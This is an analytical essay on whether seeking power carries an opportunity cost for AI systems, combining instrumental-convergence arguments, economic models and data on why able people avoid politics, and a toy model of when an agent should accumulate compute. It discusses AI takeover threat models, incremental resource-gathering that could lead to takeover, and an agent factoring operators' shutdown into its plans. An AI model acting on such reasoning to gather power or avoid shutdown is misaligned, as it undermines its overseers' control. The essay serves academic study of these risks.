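# Whether seeking power has an opportunity cost for AI

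## Power, opportunity cost and the question about AI

Opportunity cost is the value of the best alternative that an agent gives up when it puts a scarce resource to one use. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow uses himself as an example. Being a billionaire might help him pursue his ends, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he doesn't value the wealth more than the time it would take to get it, even before considering the chance of failing.

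Gallow's subject is artificial intelligence. Several researchers expect that a sufficiently capable AI system would seek power, perhaps over people, almost regardless of what its designers built it to do, because power helps with nearly everything. But money also helps with nearly everything, and many able people don't spend their lives pursuing it. If they hold back because the pursuit would take them away from too much of what they would rather do, then whether to expect AI to seek power depends heavily on whether it would face the same opportunity cost. It might not, because an AI system can run as many copies at once and has no family life to give up.

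### The terms

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. A parent's final goals might include her children's happiness, while her salary is normally just a means to other things. An AI's final goals could be much stranger. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) imagines a system whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, and another whose goal is to calculate decimal places of pi indefinitely.

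Power here means control over resources, options or other agents that the holder can use for many different purposes. Such resources include money, energy and compute, which is the chips and running time an AI system needs to work. A key that opens only one shed may be useful, but it gives its holder hardly any power because it serves so few purposes.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) defines power in terms of the lotteries available to an agent, where a lottery is a probability distribution over final outcomes. In the simplest of Tarsney's definitions, situation A gives an agent more power than situation B if A offers every lottery that B does and some others (L(B) ⊂ L(A), where L is the set of lotteries available in a situation). An agent that moves from B to A gives up nothing, since it can still do whatever it could have done in B. Tarsney concedes that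 real choices rarely look like this. Most, if not all, have an opportunity cost because they rule out some possibilities that another choice would have left open.

The opportunity cost of a choice is only the best alternative given up. A surgeon who spends Saturday canvassing for a candidate could have operated, slept or taken her children swimming, but she could not have done all three, so her opportunity cost is the one she would have picked. If she had unlimited Saturdays, canvassing would have no opportunity cost.

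### Useful to have, rational to pursue

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals will pursue the same means, including resources and power. An agent that calculates pi and one that counts grains of sand have unrelated goals, but both could use a bigger computer. Bostrom describes several instrumental values whose "attainment would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized" across many different final goals and situations, and he infers that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He lists self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, cognitive enhancement, better technology and more resources. Later writers often group these under the heading of power.

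Gallow points out that the statement makes two claims, that power and resources would probably be useful for the agent to have and that it would probably be rational for the agent to pursue them. Bostrom moves from the first to the second with the word "implying", which Gallow thinks is a bad inference. The billionaire example is his counterexample, since the money would be useful but pursuing it would still be a mistake. The same inference appears in other summaries of the idea. Thorstad's *What power-seeking theorems do not show* glosses instrumental convergence as the claim that many agents will find power conducive to their goals "and hence" will pursue it. Talk of what an AI "will be incentivised" to do is also ambiguous between the two claims.

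The difference matters because only the claim about pursuit predicts behaviour. Inferring pursuit from usefulness requires knowing what resources the pursuit takes, how likely it is to succeed, what happens if it fails, and what else the agent could have done, which is the opportunity cost. Opportunity cost is the part of the gap between the two claims that would remain even if success were certain and nobody punished a failed attempt.

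Seeking power can have an opportunity cost for an AI, just as it can for a person. Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible. It would be irrational for this agent to seek power by hoarding resources or inventing new technology, because doing either would take time it could use to fetch the milk.

One could try to close the gap by defining "power" as the ability to pursue one's ends effectively and without cost, so that more of it is always worth having. Gallow objects that cost-free birthday candles are worth having in the same sense, and nobody predicts that superintelligent machines will collect them.

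Bostrom's paper repeatedly acknowledges costs. He allows that an agent might prefer less knowledge if learning takes time and storage, and that it has to weigh the benefits of new technology against the costs of obtaining it, learning to use it and integrating it with existing technology. He also says that agents that lack the technology to acquire resources at low cost may often find it not worth investing in getting more. The disagreement is therefore more about how large the costs would be for an advanced AI than about whether they count. Gallow tests Bostrom's claim about what agents would pursue with formal decision theory and finds much less convergence than Bostrom did, but the informal question of how large the costs are comes first.

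### Four reasons the cost might be different

People have suggested to Gallow that a superintelligence would have to give up much less than a human-level agent to get resources and technology, but he distrusts this. The suggestion could be based on any of four separate claims, which are easy to confuse.

The most familiar opportunity cost is time. A person has one body and a fixed number of waking hours, so an evening spent at a fundraiser can't be spent on other things. But many copies (running instances) of the same AI model can operate at once. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) notes that artificial systems are far easier to duplicate than brains and need not tire after a few hours. An AI could therefore have some copies gather influence while the others continued its ordinary work. On this view, copying removes the limit on time that made Gallow's billion not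 worth pursuing.

Another claim is that an AI's resources are fungible, meaning that it can switch them from one use to another with little loss. The same chips can play chess and then draft contracts, whereas human talents, such as skill at the cello, are hard to convert to other uses. Bostrom goes further and argues that with mature technology an agent could process basic resources such as matter and free energy to serve almost any goal. Such an agent could accumulate resources before knowing how it would use them. But this doesn't obviously make opportunity cost smaller, because a chip that can do anything always has an alternative use.

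A doctor who leaves medicine at thirty-five to run for office may find, after losing, that her skills are out of date and her post has been filled. This is lock-in, the loss of other options that follows from a choice that is hard to reverse. An AI system has no seniority to lose. Bostrom pictures software agents that swap memories and download skills, and such an agent might change roles about as easily as it loads a file.

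The remaining claim is about the agent's goals, which can be satiable or scalable. A satiable goal can be met in full, after which more resources add little or nothing. Counting the grains of sand on Boracay is an example, since the job is large but finite. A scalable goal can always be taken further with more resources, such as computing the digits of pi, which never run out. Many human wants seem closer to satiable. If AI goals tend to be closer to scalable, an AI would keep finding uses for power long after a person had enough.

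Some of these claims can be true without the others. Copying, fungible resources and the lack of a career affect what an AI would give up by seeking power, while a scalable goal affects what it would gain. A scalable goal can also raise the opportunity cost, because an agent that could always be computing more digits loses some whenever it uses its chips for anything else. A system with ten thousand copies and a modest, satiable goal might give up almost nothing by seeking power and still have no use for it.

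### Competing uses and complements

How much an agent gives up by seeking power depends partly on how doing so affects its other aims. Seeking power competes with those aims when it takes time or resources away from them, and complements them when it makes the agent's other work toward them more valuable. For Gallow, making a billion dollars would mostly compete with philosophy. For someone who wants to build a hospital, raising money is a complement, because the plans and the medical training are worth very little without it.

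Acquiring a complement takes time that could go to the work itself, and the argument about AI most easily goes wrong by overlooking this. Take a system that runs protein simulations on a fixed allotment of compute. More chips would let it achieve more in every later hour of simulation, so chips are a complement to its work. But any running time the system spends bargaining for chips is time it doesn't spend on proteins. If the bargaining drags on, or the project ends next week, the system would have done better to keep simulating. Pointing out that power helps with everything establishes that chips are a complement, but it doesn't account for the time spent getting them.

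Complements can also take resources to maintain, as Bostrom illustrates in a footnote about the sea squirt. The larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself there permanently, and then digests part of its own brain. The brain was a complement to the search for a rock, so the animal needs it less once the search is over.

### What "no opportunity cost" could mean

The claim that seeking power has no opportunity cost for an AI could mean any of three things, and each is false under different conditions.

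On the strictest reading, the resource isn't scarce, so using it to gain power leaves enough for everything else. A data centre with idle machines overnight is roughly in this position, but the reading fails once those machines are all in use. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) formalizes a related idea. In its model, an agent divides its resources among separate regions of a universe, and a "free lunch" is a plan that yields new resources from one region without needing any from the agent's existing pool, so it is compatible with whatever the agent is doing elsewhere.

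On a looser reading, an agent that seeks power gives up resources at first but later recovers them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call this a "cheap lunch" and give the example of solar panels, which take a good deal of energy to make and later return it. They prove that if a cheap lunch is available in a region the agent doesn't care about, and the resources gained would let the agent achieve a strictly better result elsewhere than it could without outside resources, then every optimal strategy takes resources from that region.

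The model's result depends largely on two conditions. The plan may draw only on resources that the agent's strategy for the other regions leaves unallocated, so the energy for the panels must be unused at the time. The agent also scores a history by its final state alone, so waiting in itself never lowers the score. For Gallow's milk-fetching agent, by contrast, the delay is the only drawback. A system also loses energy overall if its operators switch it off before the panels have generated as much energy as was spent on them.

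On the loosest reading, seeking power does have an opportunity cost, but one too small to matter beside the gain. Carlsmith points out that most people don't devote themselves to starting a billion-dollar company, since the returns to the effort are too low, but most would walk across the street to pick up a billion-dollar check. The walk takes a few minutes that they could have spent on something else, but that loss is negligible compared with the check. Carlsmith takes this to show that human restraint reflects human circumstances, and that people do seek power when it takes little effort. That seems right, and it fits Gallow's example well enough, because Gallow was describing the company, not the check. Neither example settles which of the two choices an AI would face.

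The strict and loose readings can give different results even within a single case. Bostrom suggests that an agent whose goal is to make 32 paperclips might acquire resources without limit, because it could always run one more test to make sure that it had made 32, provided there is "no relevant cost" to doing so. The benefit of each further test shrinks steeply, so before long even a tiny cost would no longer be small compared with the gain, and the agent would continue only if it had literally nothing better to do with the resources. The argument about this agent therefore requires something close to the strict reading, though the loose one might be enough for an agent with a scalable goal.

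### Gathering resources and taking control

"Seeking power" can mean anything from renting another server to overthrowing a government, and there is no reason to expect the same answer about opportunity cost for both. Renting a server costs a fee and rarely makes enemies. Tarsney observes that power, as he defines it, need not come at anyone's expense. If each friend in a group would accept any pizza topping another suggested, every one of them has absolute power over the pizza. But when agents want different things and refuse to defer, one agent's power has to come at least partly at the expense of another's, and an AI that wanted control over people would have to spend resources on overcoming them.

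An AI that attempts a takeover gives up what it could have gained without one. In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, Carlsmith (2024) calls the most it could get without an attempt its "best benign alternative", which is the opportunity cost of the takeover. He argues that the classic case for AI risk relies heavily on the assumption that some AIs could take over very easily, by many routes and with a very high chance of success. For such an AI, the alternative hardly matters. If success is less than nearly certain, the choice depends much more on how bad a failed attempt would be by the AI's own values, and how well it could have done by trading and working within the rules. Benson-Tilsen and Soares get a similar result from their model, in which the agent trades and cooperates only as long as this brings in more than taking the resources by force.

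Cheap copies and interchangeable chips could let an AI gather modest resources while giving up almost nothing, though a takeover could still have a high opportunity cost. But modest resource gathering could also lead to a takeover. Carlsmith notes in a 2024 essay that a takeover need not begin as an attempt at one, and that AI systems might at first seek only somewhat more freedom or resources. Each step could have a low opportunity cost when the system takes it, and could also change the opportunity cost of the next.

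## Why able people often do not seek power

Economists studying who enters politics usually start with the limit on a person's time, because a full-time office takes most of the hours that would otherwise go to paid work. Suppose a heart surgeon and a shop assistant are both thinking of running for mayor. The job would offer them the same salary, status and hours, but the surgeon would have to give up a much larger income, and perhaps the work she likes best. If they want the office equally, the shop assistant is more likely to run.

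*The Elusive Quest for Good Politicians*, a set of lecture slides, expresses this account as R + W = M(a). R is the "ego rents", or psychological rewards, of being a politician, W is a politician's wage, and M(a) is the market income of someone with ability a. Market income rises with ability, but in the simplest version the rewards of office don't, so everyone above the ability level where the two sides are equal stays out of politics. Economists call this adverse selection because the less able people are the ones who enter.

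Income is only a rough measure of what a person gives up by running for office. A mathematician on a modest salary who finds his work absorbing might lose as much as the surgeon would, but tax records don't show how much people enjoy their jobs.

### Two models of running for office

In *Bad politicians*, Caselli and Morelli (2004) built this account into a model of an election. Citizens have either high or low ability. In private life, an able citizen earns k and a less able one earns 1, where k is greater than 1. Office is worth B to anyone who holds it, counting salary, status and later earnings. Running costs C, win or lose, and a losing candidate goes back to her old income. All voters prefer able politicians, who provide the same public services for less tax. But voters have to judge ability from the campaign, and some less able candidates campaign well enough to pass for able.

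An able citizen whose chance of winning is q will run only if

q(B − k) ≥ C

The left side is the chance of winning multiplied by how much more office is worth than private life, and it has to cover the cost of the campaign. A less able citizen who passes for able has the same chance of winning but gives up only 1, so he runs if q(B − 1) ≥ C. He is therefore willing to run whenever the able citizen is, and often when she isn't.

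Suppose office is worth 5, an able citizen earns 4 outside it, and a less able citizen earns 1. A campaign costs 0.5, and each candidate has a 40 percent chance of winning. Before campaign costs, the able citizen's expected gain from running is 0.4, so she would lose by running. The less able citizen's expected gain is 1.6, so he runs. As able citizens drop out, the remaining candidates' chance of winning rises. Once it reaches 50 percent, able citizens do equally well by running or staying out, so no more of them drop out.

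The model implies that the competence of elected politicians rises with the rewards of office and falls with the market income of able people and the cost of campaigning. If the rewards of office minus the cost of campaigning are less than an able citizen's market income, she won't run even if she is certain to win. Perfectly informed voters wouldn't fix this, since they can't elect people who aren't on the ballot. Caselli and Morelli stress that all their results hold even if psychological rewards are the only reason anyone wants office.

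Those rewards can depend on who already holds office. If most politicians are incompetent, holding office carries less prestige and an able newcomer gets less done. This lowers B, so able people stay away and the politicians remain incompetent. Two countries with the same population and the same salaries could therefore end up with politicians of very different competence.

Caselli and Morelli's model has so many offices that no single candidate affects how well the country is run. In *Paying Politicians*, Messner and Polborn (2003) modeled a small group that has to fill one post. Their example is university committees, which can demand a lot of work and usually pay nothing. Each potential candidate has a private cost of serving, which includes the opportunity cost of her time but can be negative if she enjoys the job. Everyone knows how competent the candidates are, and the group elects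 the most competent candidate who runs. If nobody runs, everybody gets a poor default outcome.

In this model, an able candidate may hold back even if her time is worth no more than anyone else's. Suppose a department needs someone to chair a committee. Every member gets a benefit of 10 if the better of two candidates serves, 8 if the weaker one does, and 0 if the chair stays empty. The burden of serving would reduce the better candidate's benefit by 5, so running would leave her with 5. If she thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the weaker candidate will run, she can expect an average of only 4 from staying out, so she runs.

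Now suppose the department pays the chair 1, and this raises the chance that the weaker candidate runs to 90 percent. Running is now worth 6 to the better candidate and staying out about 7.2, so she leaves the job to him. He can't free-ride on her in the same way, because his decision matters only if she stays out, and then the job goes unfilled unless he runs.

Messner and Polborn prove that, under fairly mild conditions, bad candidates are more likely to run than good ones. They also show that raising pay can lower the quality of candidates, though if pay is high enough, its direct attraction outweighs the temptation to free-ride.

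### Swedish politicians

Both models imply that able people should be less willing to run for office. *Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) compares this prediction with data on every candidate for Sweden's parliament and municipal councils from 1982 to 2010. The data cover over 200,000 people and are linked to tax, education and family registers.

For men born between 1951 and 1980, the data also included results from the army's enlistment tests, which most took at eighteen. A written test gave each man a cognitive score from 1 to 9, with 5 for the middle fifth of those tested and 9 for the top 4 percent. Psychologists then interviewed the men who scored at least 5 and gave them a leadership score on the same scale, based on traits such as social maturity and emotional stability.

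The table gives average cognitive and leadership scores for 2011 from Dal Bó and colleagues. Politicians scored above the population averages of 5.1 on the cognitive test and 5.3 on the leadership test, and the gap grew with rank.

| Group | Leadership score | Cognitive score | Yearly labour earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council candidates who lost | 5.5 | 5.5 | 286 |
| Municipal councillors | 5.8 | 5.9 | 379 |
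| Mayors | 6.4 | 6.2 | 679 |
| Members of parliament | 6.6 | 6.4 | 802 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.4 | 6.2 | 1,046 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.8 | 6.7 | 1,926 |
| Medical doctors | 6.5 | 7.4 | 640 |
| Academic economists | 5.9 | 7.0 | 530 |

These politicians tended to have high earning power outside politics, especially those in full-time offices, which required them to give up those earnings. Dal Bó and colleagues compared each person's earnings with those of others of the same sex, age group, education and sector, excluding years in full-time politics. On this measure, councillors averaged 0.58 standard deviations above the population mean, mayors 1, and members of parliament 1.4. Mayors earned about a third less than company heads with the same test scores.

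Local politics in Sweden takes less time than it does in the models, which could explain some of this. Nearly all council members are "leisure politicians", who keep their ordinary jobs and are paid only for the meetings they attend. But this explanation doesn't apply to the mayors and members of parliament, who work full-time.

To account for them, Dal Bó and colleagues wrote down a model that includes a taste for politics. A young person decides whether to become a part-time politician. Doing so costs her nothing at first, but it divides her attention and lowers her later private earnings from g to (1 − d)g. With probability s she rises to a full-time post that pays w. She enters if

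m + s(w − (1 − d)g) ≥ dg

where m is the value she places on political work for its own sake. The right side is the opportunity cost, the earnings she loses because politics distracted her from her career. If her party never appoints the mayor, then s is close to zero and only m can outweigh that cost. Yet councillors from such parties had cognitive scores about 1.3 points above the average in their municipality. Dal Bó and colleagues conclude that able people must often have strong motives to serve that have nothing to do with pay.

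Other patterns in the records do look like the effect of opportunity cost. Nearly all mayors come from the top of a party's list. Where the mayor's pay was one standard deviation higher relative to local earnings, the people at the top of the lists had leadership scores 0.28 standard deviations higher and cognitive scores 0.19 higher. In occupations where earnings climb steeply with age, the people who went into politics scored less far above their colleagues, and in a few of the steepest they scored below average. These are only correlations, and towns that pay their mayors well may differ in other ways.

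The records also reflect both people's decisions to run and parties' decisions about whom to put forward. Test scores fall more or less steadily from the top of a party's list to the bottom, so parties seem to promote their abler members. Able people could therefore be reluctant to enter politics and still be over-represented among the winners.

Most able Swedes still don't go into politics. Going by the sample sizes that Dal Bó and colleagues report, around 53,000 of 7 million adults, fewer than one in a hundred, stood for a municipal council in a typical election. Even if able people were ten times as likely to stand as the average adult, more than nine out of ten of them would stay out. The Swedish results are good evidence that a high opportunity cost doesn't leave politics to the less able, but they don't explain why nearly everyone, able or not, stays out.

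### What happens when politicians' pay goes up

A pay rise is a more direct test, because it changes the reward for holding office without changing what candidates could earn elsewhere. In September 2000, Finland raised the salaries of its members of parliament by about 35 percent on average. *Pay for Politicians and Candidate Selection* (Kotakorpi and Poutvaara, 2010) compares the education of parliamentary candidates before and after the rise. Its control group is candidates for municipal councils, whose members earn only a modest fee for meetings.

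Among new women candidates aged 25 to 50, the share with at least a master's degree rose by about 5 percentage points more than in the control group, from a base of roughly a quarter. For men the estimate was −0.6 points, with a standard error of 2.1, so there was no sign of an effect. Kotakorpi and Poutvaara suggest that the salary attracted women more because they had lower wages outside politics. This explanation fits the opportunity-cost account well, but the estimate for women has a standard error of 2.5 points, and for new candidates it is statistically significant only after adjusting for age and party.

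Italy allows a sharper comparison because mayors' pay jumps at nine population thresholds, so towns of nearly the same size can pay their mayors quite different wages. *Do Better Paid Politicians Perform Better?* (Gagliarducci and Nannicini, 2008) used these jumps to study all Italian municipalities from 1993 to 2007. According to Kotakorpi and Poutvaara's summary, it found that higher pay attracts better-educated candidates.

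In *Choosing not to lead*, Caria, Cerina and Nieddu found that higher pay in Italian towns attracted better-educated councillors and members of the local executive, but not better-educated mayors. In low-paying councils, the mayor had almost two more years of schooling than the median councillor, but in high-paying ones there was no difference.

Caria and colleagues attribute this to working hours. Being mayor pays better but is full-time, whereas a seat on the executive pays less but is part-time, so educated politicians take the executive seat and keep their careers. If this explanation is right, these politicians want some power but turn down more because of the time it takes.

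But higher pay doesn't always attract better-educated people. Cerqua, Nocito and Pinto (2026), in *Pay Incentives to Run for Local Governments*, found that a large rise in local politicians' pay brought more people into politics. In an earlier version (2025), they reported that in the poorest places the raise drew in councillors who had less education but had done white-collar work.

These studies all vary the money while the hours stay the same. They support the idea that people weigh office against their alternatives, but only Caria and colleagues' explanation is specifically about time.

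### Other reasons to hold back

Suppose the surgeon has a second body that can serve as mayor while the first keeps operating. She no longer gives up her income k, so in Caselli and Morelli's model she runs if qB ≥ C. With the able citizen's numbers from before, her expected gain rises from 0.4 to 2, far more than the campaign's cost of 0.5, so she now runs. Only a shortage of time was holding her back, but people also stay out of politics for reasons that a second body wouldn't remove.

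Able people might expect to lose. In Finland about 2,000 candidates compete for 200 seats in parliament, and the odds of reaching the top are much worse. If the surgeon's chance of winning were 5 percent, her expected gain would be 0.25, and she wouldn't run even if she had a second body. But this depends on what the campaign requires. If it takes only her Saturdays, the second body can do the canvassing and almost any chance is worth taking. The second body doesn't help if the campaign takes money or turns colleagues at the hospital against her.

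Other able people don't seek power because they would hate the job. Messner and Polborn's cost of serving combines the value of a candidate's time with how much she would like or dislike the work, so their model treats a busy professor and a shy one alike. If both had unlimited time, the busy one might well serve, but the shy one would still dread the meetings. Caselli and Morelli add that able people find it frustrating to govern alongside incompetent colleagues, and having more time wouldn't change that.

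Some people don't seek power because of their principles. Caselli and Morelli treat honesty as a separate part of a politician's quality. Dishonest politicians get more out of office because they take bribes, so honest ones have less reason to run. A person might also refuse to lie to voters, or think it wrong to rule people who haven't agreed to it. Extra time wouldn't make her less scrupulous, but it might let her try honest routes to power that used to take too long.

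A person who already has what she wants also has little use for power. But if she would give up nothing else by seeking it, this holds only when her wants are almost completely met. The better candidate for the committee was content to get 8 out of a possible 10 and leave the work to her colleague. She would have run if she could have served without giving anything up, because 10 is better than 8.

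People can also be very able at things that don't win power. Some writers on AI argue that power comes more from authority and trust than from strategic reasoning. A president, for example, can mobilize a country because its people accept the government as legitimate, even if his advisers are better strategists. Games such as Go and Diplomacy can give the opposite impression because their designers left out most of what matters outside the game.

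The Swedish scores give this some support. Academic economists scored 0.8 points higher than mayors on the cognitive test but half a point lower on leadership. However, cognitive scores also rise with political rank, so reasoning ability seems to help in politics too. Doctors outscored mayors on both tests, so many of them could presumably have competed for office and preferred medicine.

If voters don't trust a surgeon, giving her a second body with the same reputation won't change that. Likewise, an AI system doesn't gain authority over anyone just by getting better at programming. It could also have the skills of a successful politician, but that is a separate claim.

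### How much depends on time

It is hard to say how often lack of time keeps people from seeking power. Serving on a Swedish council takes mostly spare time, yet fewer than one adult in a hundred stands for election. This suggests that lack of time isn't the main obstacle for most people, although they have other uses for their spare time and there are only about 13,000 seats. Time may matter more to people who already want some power, such as the educated Italian politicians who would rather not be mayor.

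The reasons many able people do not seek power affect what we can infer from them about AI. If a surgeon stays out of politics only because her patients need her time, then an AI system with her skills and goals but no shortage of time would probably run for office. If she stays out because she would lose, would hate the work, or thinks the available means are wrong, then having more time gives such a system no new reason to seek power.

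An AI might also lack those other restraints. It may not mind long meetings, and its training may or may not have given it scruples. But we would need a separate argument that it lacks each restraint, because having more time doesn't imply that it lacks any of them.

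## A model of when gaining power is worth its cost

An AI system has limited compute and time, even if it has none of the other restraints that keep people out of politics. A simple model can show when such a system should gather more compute and when it should do its work instead. The model's numbers are invented, so it doesn't estimate how fast any real system could grow.

### One hundred units and ten periods

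The agent starts with 100 units of compute and has 10 periods to use them. In each period, it can use each unit either to produce one unit of whatever its goal is, such as a solved protein structure, or to gain more compute, perhaps by earning money to rent machines. Each unit used to gain compute adds a fifth of a unit to the agent's stock from the next period on, so the stock grows by 20 percent if the agent uses every unit this way. Compute never wears out, and whatever remains after the last period is worth nothing to the agent.

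An agent that produces from the start makes 100 units in each of 10 periods, or 1,000 in total. If it spends the first period gaining resources, it has 120 units of compute for the remaining nine periods and makes 1,080. An agent that gains resources for k periods and then produces makes

100 × 1.2^k × (10 − k)

Each further period of gaining resources makes the stock larger but leaves one period fewer in which to use it.

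| Periods spent gaining resources (k) | Compute when production starts | Periods left for production | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 120 | 9 | 1,080 |
| 2 | 144 | 8 | 1,152 |
| 3 | 173 | 7 | 1,210 |
| 4 | 207 | 6 | 1,244 |
| 5 | 249 | 5 | 1,244 |
| 6 | 299 | 4 | 1,194 |
| 7 | 358 | 3 | 1,075 |
| 8 | 430 | 2 | 860 |
| 9 | 516 | 1 | 516 |
| 10 | 619 | 0 | 0 |

The agent does best by gaining resources for four or five periods, which gives it about 24 percent more output than producing throughout. If it continues for eight periods, it has more than four times its original compute but produces less than if it had never sought more.

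The formula assumes that the agent gains resources first and produces afterwards, which is the best order. If an agent produced in one period and gained resources in the next, it could swap the two, produce from a stock 20 percent larger, and still end up with the same amount of compute. Dividing the compute between the two uses within a period doesn't help either, because whichever use is better for one unit is better for every unit.

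### When another period pays

Suppose the agent has n periods left, including the present one, and a stock of S units. If it produces from now on, it makes S × n. If it first spends one period gaining resources at a growth rate of g, it makes S × (1 + g) × (n − 1). The second amount is larger when

g > 1/(n − 1)

An agent that uses a unit of compute to gain resources this period gives up one unit of output. In return, it gets g extra units of compute, each of which can produce one unit of output in each of the remaining n − 1 periods. The exchange increases total output if g × (n − 1) is more than 1. This condition doesn't depend on how much compute the agent already has, so an agent with a million units should stop gaining resources at the same time as an agent with ten.

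With 10 periods left, the growth rate has to exceed 1/9, or about 11 percent. The threshold is about 17 percent with seven periods left and exactly 20 percent with six, which is why four and five periods of growth give the same total. Because the threshold rises as time runs out, an agent that has stopped growing never has a reason to start again.

At a growth rate of 5 percent, an agent with 10 periods left would produce less if it spent any of them gaining resources. Spending one period this way would leave it with 105 units for nine periods, for a total output of 945 units instead of 1,000. It would increase total output only if more than 21 periods remained, since at 21 the totals are equal (105 × 20 and 100 × 21 are both 2,100).

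### How the agent recovers the cost

The agent incurs an opportunity cost in every period it spends gaining resources, because it could have used the same compute for production. In the first period it gives up 100 units of output, but the 20 units of compute it gains would produce 180 over the next nine periods. In the fourth period it gives up 173 and gets back 207, but in the sixth it would give up 249 and get back only 199.

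The agent loses more output in each successive period it spends gaining power, because it has more compute that it could be using for its goal. Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model has no such loss, because only the final state counts.

Whether the agent recovers its loss depends on the growth rate and how much time it has. With 100 periods instead of 10, and the same 20 percent growth rate, the agent would spend the first 94 periods gaining resources and would have about 2.8 billion units of compute when it began to produce. Someone who watched only the first 90 periods might reasonably conclude that it wanted compute for its own sake.

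The rule does not depend on the agent's goal. An agent that wants digits of pi and one that wants protein structures would both spend the first four periods gaining resources, and an observer who knew the growth rate and the horizon could predict this without knowing either goal. This is instrumental convergence on a small scale. At 5 percent growth, however, both agents would start producing immediately, so they would still behave alike but would not seek power.

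In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) likewise hold that the value of extra resources depends on the system and its constraints. Tarsney proves that an agent with almost any goals would give something up or take some risk to get more of an all-purpose resource, if the resource makes it better at achieving everything. He doesn't show how much it would give up. In the 100-unit model, that depends on the growth rate and the time remaining.

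The goal drops out of the model only because of two assumptions. The first is that output is proportional to compute, so doubling compute always doubles output. This would not hold for a system that also needed laboratory samples, which would soon have more chips than it could use. The second is that the agent doesn't care when the output arrives. Economists studying the same problem have examined timing in the most detail.

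### Investment and consumption

In economics, the choice between gaining resources and producing is the choice between investment and consumption. A society can consume what it makes this year or put some of it into machines and consume more later. Economists use models of optimal growth to find the split between the two that gives people the most satisfaction over the whole period.

In the version closest to the 100-unit model, output is proportional to capital, without the diminishing returns that economists usually assume, and satisfaction is proportional to consumption. *Solution Existence Theorems for Finite Horizon Optimal Economic Growth Problems*, a 2020 paper, calls this combination "linear-linear" and proves that it has an optimal solution.

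Vu, Kaya and Nguyen (2023), in *Solution to an Open Question about Optimal Economic Growth Models*, completed the description of that solution. In their model, A is the output from each unit of capital, σ is the growth rate of the labor force, which spreads the capital more thinly, and λ is the rate at which people discount later consumption. If A is greater than σ + λ and the planning period is long enough, the society should invest everything it produces and then, at a certain moment, switch to consuming everything. The switch comes ρ periods before the end, where

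ρ = (1/(σ + λ)) × ln(A/(A − σ − λ))

As σ and λ approach zero, ρ approaches 1/A. With A at 20 percent, the society should switch to consuming five periods before the end, much as the agent with 100 units should. With A at 5 percent, it should switch 20 periods before the end, so a society with only 10 periods should consume from the start. The results differ slightly from those of the 100-unit model because growth here is continuous and new capital is productive immediately.

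The abrupt switch comes from the linearity. *Variational Methods & Optimal Control*, a set of lecture notes, finds the same pattern in a fishery that either leaves the fish to breed or catches them at full capacity. A person who saved like this would live on nothing for years and then spend everything. People usually spread their consumption out because the first meal of the day is worth more to them than the fifth.

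Economists express this with a condition called the Euler equation, which *Chapter 10. Time*, another set of lecture notes, gives as

u′(c_t) = β(1 + r)u′(c_{t+1})

Here u′(c) is the value of a little more consumption to someone who already has c, β is the weight on the next period relative to this one, and r is the return on saving. When the condition holds, moving a little consumption from one period to the next brings no improvement. If satisfaction is linear in consumption, u′ is the same at every level, so the two sides normally can't be equal and the saver saves either as much or as little as possible.

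The 100-unit agent behaves very differently if each additional unit of output in a period is worth less to it than the last. Suppose that doubling a period's output always adds the same value, whether it goes from 10 to 20 or from 100 to 200. The agent still weighs all periods equally, and its compute still grows at up to 20 percent. By the Euler equation, its output should rise by 20 percent per period while it is still gaining resources. In the first period, its best plan is to use 60 percent of its compute for production and 40 percent for gaining resources. Output is 60 units in that period, then 72, 86 and 104 in the next three. With six periods left, the agent stops gaining resources and produces about 124 units in each remaining period.

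This agent stops at the same point as the original one, but it has accumulated only 24 percent more compute instead of 107 percent more. Most people's aims are probably closer to this case, since they need to eat and see their friends every week. Unlike most people, an AI system that cared only about its total output over the whole period would have a reason to postpone all its other work.

### Discounting the future

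An agent discounts the future if it values output less the later it comes. With a discount rate of 10 percent per period, a unit of output next period is worth 1/1.1, or about 0.91, of a unit now. Discounting makes gaining resources less attractive, because the agent gives up output now and gets the return later.

In the rule, n − 1 was simply the number of later periods in which the extra compute could produce. With discounting, each of those periods counts for less than the one before. If d is the value now of a unit of output one period later, gaining resources for another period pays when

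g > 1/(d + d² + … + d^(n−1))

At a 10 percent discount rate, the agent with 100 units should gain resources for only two periods instead of four or five. The present value of its output is then 698, about 3 percent more than the 676 it would get by producing from the start. Without discounting, the gain was 24 percent. At a 15 percent discount rate, the agent should produce from the start.

A longer horizon doesn't always make gaining resources worthwhile, because the sum in the denominator stays below 1 divided by the discount rate however many periods remain. If the discount rate is 20 percent or more, an agent whose compute grows at 20 percent should never spend a period gaining resources, even if it can run forever. Vu and colleagues find the same threshold in continuous time, where a society should invest nothing if A ≤ σ + λ. Earlier work had left open the case in which the two are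 equal.

The model's σ also has a natural counterpart for an AI system, which is the rate at which its chips wear out or become obsolete. If that rate is steady, the stock of chips shrinks just as capital per worker does when the labor force grows. With obsolescence of 10 percent and a discount rate of 10 percent, an investment returning 20 percent would not be worth making.

An agent that cares equally about all times can still act as if it discounts the future. Suppose that, whatever it does, there is a 10 percent chance each period that its operators shut it down before the next. It then has a 90 percent chance of still running and producing next period, and an 81 percent chance the period after. Putting d = 0.9 into the rule gives two periods of gaining resources, the same answer as a 10 percent discount rate. But if gathering compute makes the operators more suspicious, it raises the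 chance of a shutdown, and this calculation understates the cost.

Discounting is also common in the theory of AI. Tarsney says that researchers in reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding some of its actions, typically assume that the system maximizes a discounted sum of rewards. The discount rate then affects how much power-seeking to expect, although a system trained with discounted rewards won't necessarily discount in the same way when it makes its own plans.

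### Growth that speeds up or meets resistance

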